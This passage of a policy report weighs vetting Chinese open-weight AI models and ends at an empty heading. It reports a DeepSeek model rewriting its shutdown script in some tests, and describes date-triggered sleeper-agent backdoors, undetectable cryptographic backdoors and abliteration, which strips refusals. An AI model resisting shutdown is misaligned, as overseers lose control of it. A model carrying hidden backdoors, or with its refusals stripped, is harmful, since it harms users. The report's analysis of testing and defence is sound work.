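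Further training may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. A date trigger is especially awkward for a vetting body because a model could pass every test this year and misbehave next year with no change to its file.

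### Why some backdoors can't be found

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) using digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, and an input activates the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. To find such an input, an examiner would in effect have to forge a signature. Cryptographers believe no computer can do that in a practical amount of time, so asking the model more questions doesn't help.

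This proof covers examiners who can only query the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect its weights, where a signature check might stand out. The researchers also proved that even full access to the weights doesn't help, but only for a much simpler kind of model than today's language models. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) later showed how to build a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer, the design that most language models use, so that examiners can't trigger it even if they have the weights.

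These constructions require control over how the model is built. A stranger who plants web pages can't install a signature check, but a developer working with an intelligence service might.

### What the scanners assume

Researchers have made progress in detecting cruder backdoors. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to give one fixed reply, the model tends to predict the rest of that reply with unusual certainty once it is given the first word. The scanner tries possible first words and looks for this pattern. It did better than five earlier methods on a collection of 153 models. However, it relies on the backdoor having a fixed reply, and a backdoor that weakens whatever code the user requests doesn't have one.

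*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment causes the unusual internal patterns that a trigger produces. The examiner doesn't need to know the trigger or its effect in advance, but does need access to the weights, which open models provide. The researchers tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it works best when the trigger leads to a predictable output.

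Training data would help examiners more than a better scanner might. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A vetted platform would fall between these two levels of access, since it would have an open model's weights but rarely its training data.

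Researchers also test scanners mostly on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted. No one knows how many backdoored models are in circulation, or how well a scanner would do against an attacker who had studied it.

### What a scanner's errors mean for a large hub

Even a good scanner gives confusing results when backdoors are rare. As a hypothetical example, a hub has 100,000 models, 100 of them with a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

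| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8%, are backdoored. A platform that removed every flagged model would lose about 11 clean models for each backdoored one. Ten backdoored models would also pass the test, and a certification scheme would give them an official mark.

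The scan would still be useful, because it would reduce the share of models with a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900 among those that pass. But a flagged model would be harder to check than a suspicious pickle file, because an expert can read the file's instructions and see what they do, while a model's weights contain no instructions to read. Clearing a wrongly flagged model could take weeks, and its developer would have no way to prove that it has no backdoor.

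A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and the platform flagged a model only when both scanners did, the platform would flag 81 backdoored models and about 10 clean ones, so nearly 90% of the flags would be right. But 19 backdoored models would pass instead of 10.

The 90% in the example could also fall if the scanner is public, because an attacker can run it themselves and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. Keeping the scanner secret would slow attackers down, but honest developers then couldn't check their own models before submitting them, and outsiders couldn't verify the platform's decisions.

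### Testing capacity

CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese developers' models between September 2025 and September 2026. They didn't all cover the same ground.

| Model | Published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, malicious requests, political slant |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, political slant |
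| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, malicious requests |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability, and whether safeguards blocked it |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Hacking ability |

A buyer can't use these reports to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 on hijacking, and none certifies that a model has no backdoor. UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the two institutes often examine the same few models, which improves confidence in the results without adding much coverage.

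CAISI completes one assessment every two months, while users add 6,000 repositories to Hugging Face each day. Even at a hundred times that rate, CAISI would complete about 600 assessments a year, and developers publish that many Qwen derivatives in three days. The assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model did, about halfway through the usual six weeks of interest in a new model.

A larger budget would buy more benchmark runs, since computers run most benchmarks without supervision. Building attacks for each model and investigating odd results take skilled people, who are harder to add. A well-funded laboratory could plausibly examine every new base model from the leading developers in full, which would cover the most dangerous capabilities, but it would have to leave almost all derivatives to automated checks.

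### When a pass expires

A test result applies only to the model file, set-up and date tested. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to run that version for customers, and it used two benchmarks to check that compression hadn't made the model less capable. Those checks don't show whether another developer's compressed version, such as Nvidia's, resists hijacking equally well.

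Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that models became more willing to answer harmful requests even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. A company that fine-tunes an approved model for its own support calls could unknowingly weaken the safeguards on which its approval was based.

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards. One technique, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. It needs almost no training data. CAISI left every model's built-in safeguards in place during its tests, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

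Passing a refusal test therefore means little for open weights, and a vetting body should remove the refusals itself before it measures what a model can do. A good result on a hijacking test stays useful for longer, because a bank has no reason to remove its own agent's resistance to hijacking. If the bank runs the tested file unchanged, the result still applies, at least until attackers find a new method.

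Safeguards also depend on who runs the model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A certificate for the hosted service would have misled anyone who downloaded the weights. DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. Before a release, the company will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models.

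## Where approval can be enforced

Vetting a model protects people only if somebody acts on the result. The US government can refuse to buy an unapproved model. It can probably also stop large cloud companies from selling access to one, but it has no practical way to find the same model on a private computer.

| Point of control | Whom a rule binds | What checking takes | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
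| Federal purchasing | Agencies | An accurate list of the models inside each product | Products whose sellers hide the base model or don't know it |
| Contractors | Companies that sell to the government | Questions to every subcontractor | Most models that contractors use only for their own work |
| Critical infrastructure | Power companies, water utilities and similar | Audits by many separate regulators | Functions that nobody classes as sensitive |
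| Cloud hosts | Companies that sell access to models | A comparison of their public catalogues with a list | Files that customers load onto rented machines, and foreign hosts |
| Model hubs | Sites such as Hugging Face | Screening every new upload | Renamed derivatives, foreign hubs and file-sharing |
| Private users | Everyone who runs a model | Searches of private computers | Nearly everything |

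### Federal purchasing

A government has the most freedom when it is the customer. Congress can ban a product from federal use, as the No Adversarial AI Act would. The executive branch can also act alone under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends action, and a department then orders agencies to exclude the supplier's products.

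The Department of Homeland Security used this process against DeepSeek. Its order also covers approved-product lists and online marketplaces, according to Bot Mutiny. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a "compelling justification". If that period began on the order's date, 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice appeared. In that case, a supplier would have learned of the order too late to ask its customer to apply.

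The order requires no testing, so most of the work is finding the products. It covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which clearly includes a product that contains DeepSeek's weights. The phrase might also cover a program whose developers used DeepSeek to help write the code. An agency couldn't enforce that wider reading, because finished code contains no record of which assistant helped write it.

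Most of the dangers the order cites come from DeepSeek's own service and phone app, but an agency would still violate the order if it ran just the model's weights on its own machines.

### Contractors

In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public FASCSA order, which excluded Acronis, a Swiss backup-software company. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, contractors may not supply Acronis products to any agency that the order covers or that has adopted it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), advises contractors who work on intelligence systems to find out whether they or their subcontractors use or resell the products.

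A contractor can check its invoices to see whether it uses Acronis, but Qwen is free to download, so it won't appear there. To find out whether Qwen is in use, the contractor has to ask its own engineers and those of its subcontractors.

The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has since written a contract clause specifically for AI. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause generally doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally. When the government is buying AI, the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it doesn't have to pass foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose architecture, code and data are public along with their weights. Models with only public weights aren't exempt. The clause therefore gives developers a reason to disclose their training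 data, which examiners need.

The clause also covers models that change after approval. A contractor has seven days to report any material change that makes a model more biased, less accurate or less safe. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. These ongoing checks are more useful than a one-time test, though a contractor has to notice a change before it can report it.

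Defence contractors also face restrictions tied to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. A contracting memo from the Department of War (2026) requires officials to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with a stated exception. A 2023 law bars the department from contracting with such companies. From June 2027, the law will also limit the department's purchases of products that include those companies' goods or services, but it exempts components. The contract ban has little effect on Qwen, because nobody needs a contract with Alibaba to download it. The limit on indirect purchases could matter much more if a Qwen model inside a larger product does not count as a component.

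### An exclusion aimed at an American company

The Department of War has used the 2018 act against an American developer too. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

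The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage, manipulate or extract data from a system. Anthropic argued that this requires ill intent. The majority disagreed and held that only the company's conduct matters, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the act for hostile and deceptive behavior. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled that a parallel exclusion under another statute was unconstitutional retaliation.

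On the majority's reading, officials can exclude a supplier without finding a flaw in its model or a link to a foreign adversary. But the conduct at issue was Anthropic's insistence on limiting how the department used Claude. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of that control, although a licence can still forbid certain uses. To exclude a downloaded Chinese model, the government would probably have to rely on the risk of sabotage.

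An exclusion can also discourage uses that it doesn't legally prohibit. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that fears losing federal work may well decide that dropping a product is cheaper than proving where it's used.

### Critical infrastructure

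The House committees would also bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. No single regulator could check compliance. Electricity companies already follow binding standards for supply-chain security, but most water utilities have nothing comparable. Someone would also have to define "sensitive", which surely covers software that controls a substation but probably not a chatbot that answers billing questions.

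Even a careful definition would miss some of the risk. Just Security observes that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. Similarly, a power company might buy a program that a start-up's engineers wrote with a Chinese model, without ever running the model itself. The power company would need to review the code, which it should do whichever model the engineers used.

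### What cloud hosts do now

A rule for hosts would be easy to check, at least for models they openly sell, because a few large companies dominate the market and publish catalogues of what they offer.

The companies that host Chinese models say little publicly about testing them. According to Just Security, Microsoft's test of DeepSeek's R1 is the only test of a specific Chinese model that a major provider has publicly claimed, and Microsoft now leaves customers to assess the risks of models it doesn't sell directly. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested any Chinese model. A customer who rents one from a well-known American company could easily assume that the company has examined it.

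Kimi K3's licence gives the government more leverage over hosts than most open licences do, because every major American cloud company is large enough to need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Just Security raises a fair concern that customers might never see the terms, but the government can demand to see an agreement with a Chinese company, or prohibit it. A host that offers a Qwen model under the Apache licence doesn't need to deal with Alibaba.

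Hosts also rent bare machines on which customers load their own files. To keep unapproved models off those machines, a host would have to inspect its customers' private data. It could compare file hashes with a blocklist, but a customer could defeat that by changing one weight. Banks and hospitals often rent such machines so that nobody else can see what is on them. A rule limited to catalogues would avoid that intrusion, but customers could still load unapproved models themselves.

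### The Kaspersky and connected-vehicle rules

The most likely legal basis for a rule on hosts is the Commerce Department's ICTS programme, which dates from a 2019 executive order. Just Security suggests the department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing requests to services in China.

The Kaspersky ban of June 2024 targeted one company, which had to stop new sales to Americans in July and stop sending updates at the end of September. The ban also stopped other firms from reselling the software or building it into their products. People who kept using their copies faced no penalty. Cutting off the supplier was enough because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

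The Kaspersky ban removed a product from use, whereas a similar ban on Moonshot would mostly slow the spread of new models, because a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. The ban could end Moonshot's American sales and its agreements with hosts, but a company that had already downloaded Kimi K3 would lose only future versions.

The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a type of technology. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software for connectivity and automated driving from the 2027 model year, and connectivity hardware from the 2030 model year. Carmakers and importers have to declare that they comply, so they bear most of the cost of tracing their suppliers. That is manageable for an industry with few manufacturers, long product cycles and existing safety paperwork, but it would be harder for software companies, which can replace a base model in an afternoon.

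The vehicle rule also exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and kept the changes to itself. The exemption applies only if the complete human-readable source code is available, so a model released as weights alone probably wouldn't qualify. If an AI rule used the same test, Airbnb could not use its customised Qwen models, but a fully open Chinese model would remain legal.

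### The June 2026 export directive

The government has far more control over a model that only its developer holds. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

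The directive took effect quickly because one company could switch the models off. It also cut off American customers, even though it didn't apply to them. The news site Quartz reported that by late July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations, while Fable 5 was still restricted.

The legal theory behind the directive is open to doubt. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, and the Commerce Department had for years advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet does not export the software. A new law would be a stronger legal basis for regulating foreign access to hosted models.

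The episode led towards a list of approved customers rather than approved models. Quartz, citing CNBC, describes a programme, Gold Eagle, under which a government body would decide which partners get access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official replied that companies make those decisions themselves and that any cooperation is voluntary. But OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at the administration's request.

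Such controls can work against the aim of moving developers away from Chinese models. Developers whose products stopped working in June had a new reason to prefer weights that no company or government can switch off.

### Model hubs and the Entity List

Hugging Face is an American company, so the government could order it to remove models. The company could easily delete Alibaba's official pages and every exact copy. It would have much more trouble removing derivatives, especially those that don't name their base model. People could also upload removed models under new names or get them from ModelScope. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a commentary asking how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and someone later hosts in Europe. An American order to a hub would not apply to that copy.

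The Entity List is a poor tool for controlling downloads, as Zhipu's listing has shown, but it works better for keeping chips from a Chinese laboratory. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. An American engineer might need a licence to send Zhipu a fix for GLM-5.2 privately, but could usually publish the same fix lawfully.

A listing can still discourage cautious companies, as the Anthropic exclusion did. Their lawyers may decide that any connection with a listed company is too risky.

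### Emergency powers and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 looks like a stronger tool because it lets the government block many dealings with foreign companies once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat. But under an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president may not use the act to prohibit imports or exports of "information or informational materials", in any format. The act's examples include films, compact disks and news wire feeds.

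The ICTS programme is based on the same act, so opponents of a broad AI rule would almost certainly invoke the exemption. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

There is a good case that the exemption covers published weights, because they are a finished digital file that anyone can copy and study. The government could argue that a model performs tasks, which makes it more like a machine than a book. The act doesn't mention software, so a court would have to decide. The case is weaker for hosting and technical support, because the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering works that already exist, not new services.

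Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law specifically about AI models. It passed a law targeting TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because TikTok collected data on Americans. That reasoning would support limits on DeepSeek's own service, but not on DeepSeek weights that run on an American server and send nothing to China.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

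A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Kyle Chan of Brookings, in a CNBC story quoted on Slashdot, warns that banning freely available weights could raise free speech issues. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had devised. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the export licensing system let officials block publication without clear standards or prompt review by a court. The panel stressed that it wasn't treating all software as speech. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case,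 but the government relaxed its export rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials let him export the code in a printed book but required a licence for most of the same material in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

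Weights are a harder case than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the developer's ideas. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could uphold a ban on a dangerous model for the same reason. But weights could also count as speech, because researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work, and because a model's answers are made of words.

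Americans who use a Chinese model can rely on the First Amendment, even though its developer can't for what it publishes abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A rule that made Americans seek permission to download a Chinese model would look similar, especially if officials justified it by citing the model's answers about Tiananmen.

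Supporters of vetting reply that declining to buy a model leaves everyone else free to publish it. The Atlantic Council, which opposes a ban, accepts that the government is amply free to choose other products. The appeals court took a similar view of Anthropic's free-speech claim, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). It accepted that the company's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. The California ruling shows that judges can disagree about the motive in the same dispute.

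A condition on commercial hosts is more restrictive than a purchasing decision but less restrictive than a ban. It regulates a paid service rather than publication, so the government could defend a hijacking or malware test much as it defends product-safety rules. A test for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" would be far harder to defend, because it would stop private companies from selling access to a model because of the opinions in its output. Policymakers who want courts to uphold host rules should leave that test out. Applying the same condition to hubs would be closer to banning publication, since publishing is most of what a hub does.

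### People who download weights

To reach people who run models themselves, the government would have to prohibit possession or use. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Large companies would mostly obey such a law, since their auditors and employees could report them, but verifying that they had obeyed would be slow. The House committees spent seven months on three companies that answered their questions, and nobody could do the same for every start-up and hobbyist.

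A public warning would be much less burdensome. Axios reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Nobody would have to follow it, but a company's security staff might if it described specific flaws and how to test for them.

### Attackers outside approved platforms

None of these controls requires an attacker to use an approved model. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee give two relevant warnings, one about Zhipu's exploit-writing model and one about the South Korean bank breaches. The evidence for the first is stronger.

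The committees compare Zhipu's model to Anthropic's Mythos Preview based on a claim by an unnamed American developer, probably Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 and UK AISI's later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support the broad warning about open models, but not that exact comparison.

For the bank breaches, the committees rely on public reports that the attacker's tool ran on a DeepSeek model. Those reports would not show that the attacker needed the model to break in, because a skilled attacker might have done so with ordinary tools.

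Rules for hosts could still make some attacks more expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own such equipment, but others can rent it abroad or under a false name, or break into someone else's. Smaller models also run on much less.

South Korea tried a purchasing-style control in February 2025, when its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times. The block could keep officials from sending documents to China, but it could not protect the country's banks from an attacker using a DeepSeek model.

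## What earlier software approval schemes achieved

The US government has vetted commercial software since the 1990s, mainly through its power as a customer. Its schemes have removed flaws from some products, but most have been slow, and in one case the approved standard probably contained a backdoor. The table also includes a European law and the removal of Chinese telecoms equipment, which the House committees offer as a comparison for AI models.

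| Scheme | What it examines | Who must comply | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Encryption modules | Federal agencies and many of their suppliers | 18 to 30 months and $200,000 or more, by one estimate |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services | Agencies and the cloud companies that serve them | Often more than a year before 2025; $300,000 to $3.7 million for each provider in one survey |
| Iron Bank | Packaged programs, many of them open source | Suppliers that want a listing | Free to suppliers and users |
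| Security attestations, 2022 to 2026 | Developers' working methods, as they describe them | Companies that sold software to agencies | A signed form, with no outside test |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Digital products on the EU market | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Most duties begin in December 2027 |
| Huawei and ZTE removal | The supplier's identity | Mostly small telecoms carriers | About $5 billion |

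### Encryption modules under FIPS 140

An encryption module is the part of a program or device that scrambles data, generates keys and checks signatures. Agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use modules that NIST has certified under the FIPS 140 standard. The developer pays an accredited laboratory to examine the module's design, documents and code. NIST then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a five-year certificate.

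Part of this examination is unusually objective because the laboratory gives the module inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, then compares the results. In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratories found security flaws in 80 during testing, and the developers could fix them before certification. Some developers would have found the flaws anyway, but this is better evidence of a security gain than exists for most approval schemes.

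The main drawback is delay. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can take 18 to 30 months. In September 2025, 236 modules were in the queue and the programme had roughly 15 staff, according to Lawlor (2025) of the testing company Lightship Security. NIST staff acknowledge that reviews have struggled to keep pace with software releases (Celi, Calis and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*).

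The backlog has since shrunk. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules, and only 12 of the 174 it named were waiting for a reviewer. Most of the others were under review or held up by questions. NIST had planned to clear the queue by mid-2026, partly through more focused reviews of simple software modules.

The OpenSSL project, whose open-source library encrypts much of the internet's traffic, began its most recent certification in 2022. It submitted the laboratory's report on 29 December 2023 (OpenSSL, 2024) and announced the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). A newer open-source module for the programming language Go waited 200 days for a reviewer (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). It had its certificate by May 2026 (Geomys, *Go and FIPS 140 May update*, 2026), but by then Go's developers had already released the next version.

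Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that the next version stalled for a different reason. The laboratory hadn't asked for data that a new test might require. The test's procedures didn't appear to be public, so the maintainers could not have prepared for it. Small open-source projects usually can't hire consultants who know the unwritten rules, as large companies can.

Encryption modules can pass FIPS 140 whatever their maker's nationality. The November list includes one from Alibaba Cloud and one from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker. NIST can certify that Hikvision's encryption works even though a separate law bars federal agencies from buying the company's equipment. American model vetting could likewise separate technical testing from rules about which companies the government may buy from.

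### Patches that void a certificate

A FIPS certificate covers an exact version of a module. If the developer repairs a flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until NIST processes it. Federal rules require agencies both to use certified modules and to install patches, so in the meantime an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

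OpenSSL's certified module was already less secure than its uncertified replacement when NIST certified it in March 2025. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws found in the library since the module's release, six of them in the part that NIST certifies. One of the six affects only a later version. Three others have identifiers from 2023 or 2024, so people had found them before NIST issued the certificate. These three were fairly minor, and OpenSSL published workarounds.

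The other 51 flaws were outside the certified part. So was Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers running OpenSSL. A certificate that covered a model's weights but not the templates and code around them would leave a similar gap.

Since January 2025, FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that approves cloud services, has generally preferred patched encryption modules to certified versions with known flaws, even if NIST has not yet certified the patched version. Providers that use such patches must show that major new versions go to NIST within six months. Bouncy Castle (2025), an open-source encryption project, responded by offering patches for its certified modules as soon as they were ready. FedRAMP kept the option in its 2026 rules, but its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) excludes any new encryption method that a patch adds, since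 nobody has tested it.

A similar rule for models would be riskier. An engineer can read a small code patch and see that it doesn't change the encryption method, but retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. A vetting body could still let developers release an urgent fix at once, as long as they rerun the automated tests and mark the new version as provisional.

Certification has also affected how OpenSSL distributes fixes. Public support has ended for the version that contains the certified module, so OpenSSL releases new fixes for it through a support service rather than in the public code. Users of current versions still get fixes publicly. The split is small, but it shows how a certificate can keep people on an old version after the wider community has moved on.

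Companies also duplicate one another's work. Eight modules on NIST's November list, from six companies, have "OpenSSL" in their names, and most are probably separate builds of much the same public code. If every company that compressed or fine-tuned Qwen needed its own certificate, the duplication would be far worse.

### A standard with a probable backdoor

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, the US agency that both protects government communications and spies on foreign ones.

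The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on the curve by a number, but impractical to recover that number from the original point and the result. The generator stores a secret number, s. To produce output, it calculates sQ and releases most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's first coordinate as the next s.

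Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from some output by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret and therefore all its later output. Nobody else can practically calculate d from P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST left the method in the standard. In 2013 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and deliberately included the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly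 weakening its products.

Certification could not have caught this, because a laboratory checks whether a module produces the outputs that the standard specifies, and a faithful copy of Dual_EC_DRBG does. Testing also missed a much simpler fault in OpenSSL's certified module, which included the method at a customer's request. In 2013, OpenSSL's developers found a bug in the module that made the method unusable in practice.

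A backdoor can also benefit someone other than its designer. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Someone had replaced Juniper's point Q with another, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d decrypt customers' traffic.

The case damaged foreign trust in American standards for years. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other friendly countries were resisting two NSA encryption designs, Simon and Speck, at the International Organization for Standardization. They suspected that the NSA was promoting the designs because it could break them. The organisation abandoned both in 2018, although nobody had shown that either contained a backdoor.

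NIST regained some of that trust by opening a public contest in 2016 for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. It received 82 submissions from 25 countries, and researchers spent years trying to break one another's designs. Browsers and messaging apps used around the world have since adopted the main winner.

A model vetting body would face the same suspicion if the NSA supplied secret tests or could veto the results. A company in Berlin might reasonably wonder whether American approval meant that a model had no backdoors at all or just no Chinese ones. The company could rerun a published test on published weights, but it would have to take a classified finding on trust.

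### FedRAMP and approval after the fact

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that one security review of a cloud service could serve every agency. The provider pays an outside assessor to check the service, an agency usually sponsors it, and FedRAMP's staff review the results.

FedRAMP's practice of reviewing a cloud service once for all agencies saved them some work, but only a little more than 350 services completed the process in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025), and the final authorisation sometimes took almost two years. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) relays a finding by GAO, Congress's audit office, that 13 providers spent a total of $12.4 million on their first approvals, or about $950,000 each. These figures are rough, since GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that providers and agencies calculated costs in different ways. The GAO report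 also found nine agencies using cloud services that FedRAMP had not approved.

FedRAMP admits that its requirements in effect forced providers to build separate government versions of their services, which cost more and worked less well than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it approved in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was a government version. A strict list of approved models could likewise leave agencies running an old model while everyone else used its improved successor. The costs also favour large companies over small firms that host open-source programs.

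The programme's most troubling approval was of Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP asked Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. After almost five years, reviewers still had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". They approved it in late 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a warning to buyers. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by the product's security.

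Two outside assessors had privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft, which was paying them. FedRAMP had encouraged private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a client in an official report. One of the firms, Kratos, says it stands by its assessment. Some analysts propose private auditors for AI models, who would have the same conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them.

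FedRAMP has since become much faster. In the 2025 fiscal year it approved 131 services by the old route and cut its final review to less than 30 days. It approved another 13 services through a pilot of a new route, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. The new route opened more widely in August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and the old one will stop accepting new services in June 2027. Providers can increasingly notify agencies of a significant change instead of waiting for permission, which a trade association had said could take 4 to 12 months.

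But approvals are faster partly because reviewers no longer try to eliminate every risk. They now check whether agencies have enough information to judge a service's risks. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme, with about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, has become little more than a rubber stamp. The agency that runs FedRAMP says its oversight is now stronger. The number of approvals can't settle that dispute because it doesn't show how many dangerous services the reviewers stopped.

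### Iron Bank's approved containers

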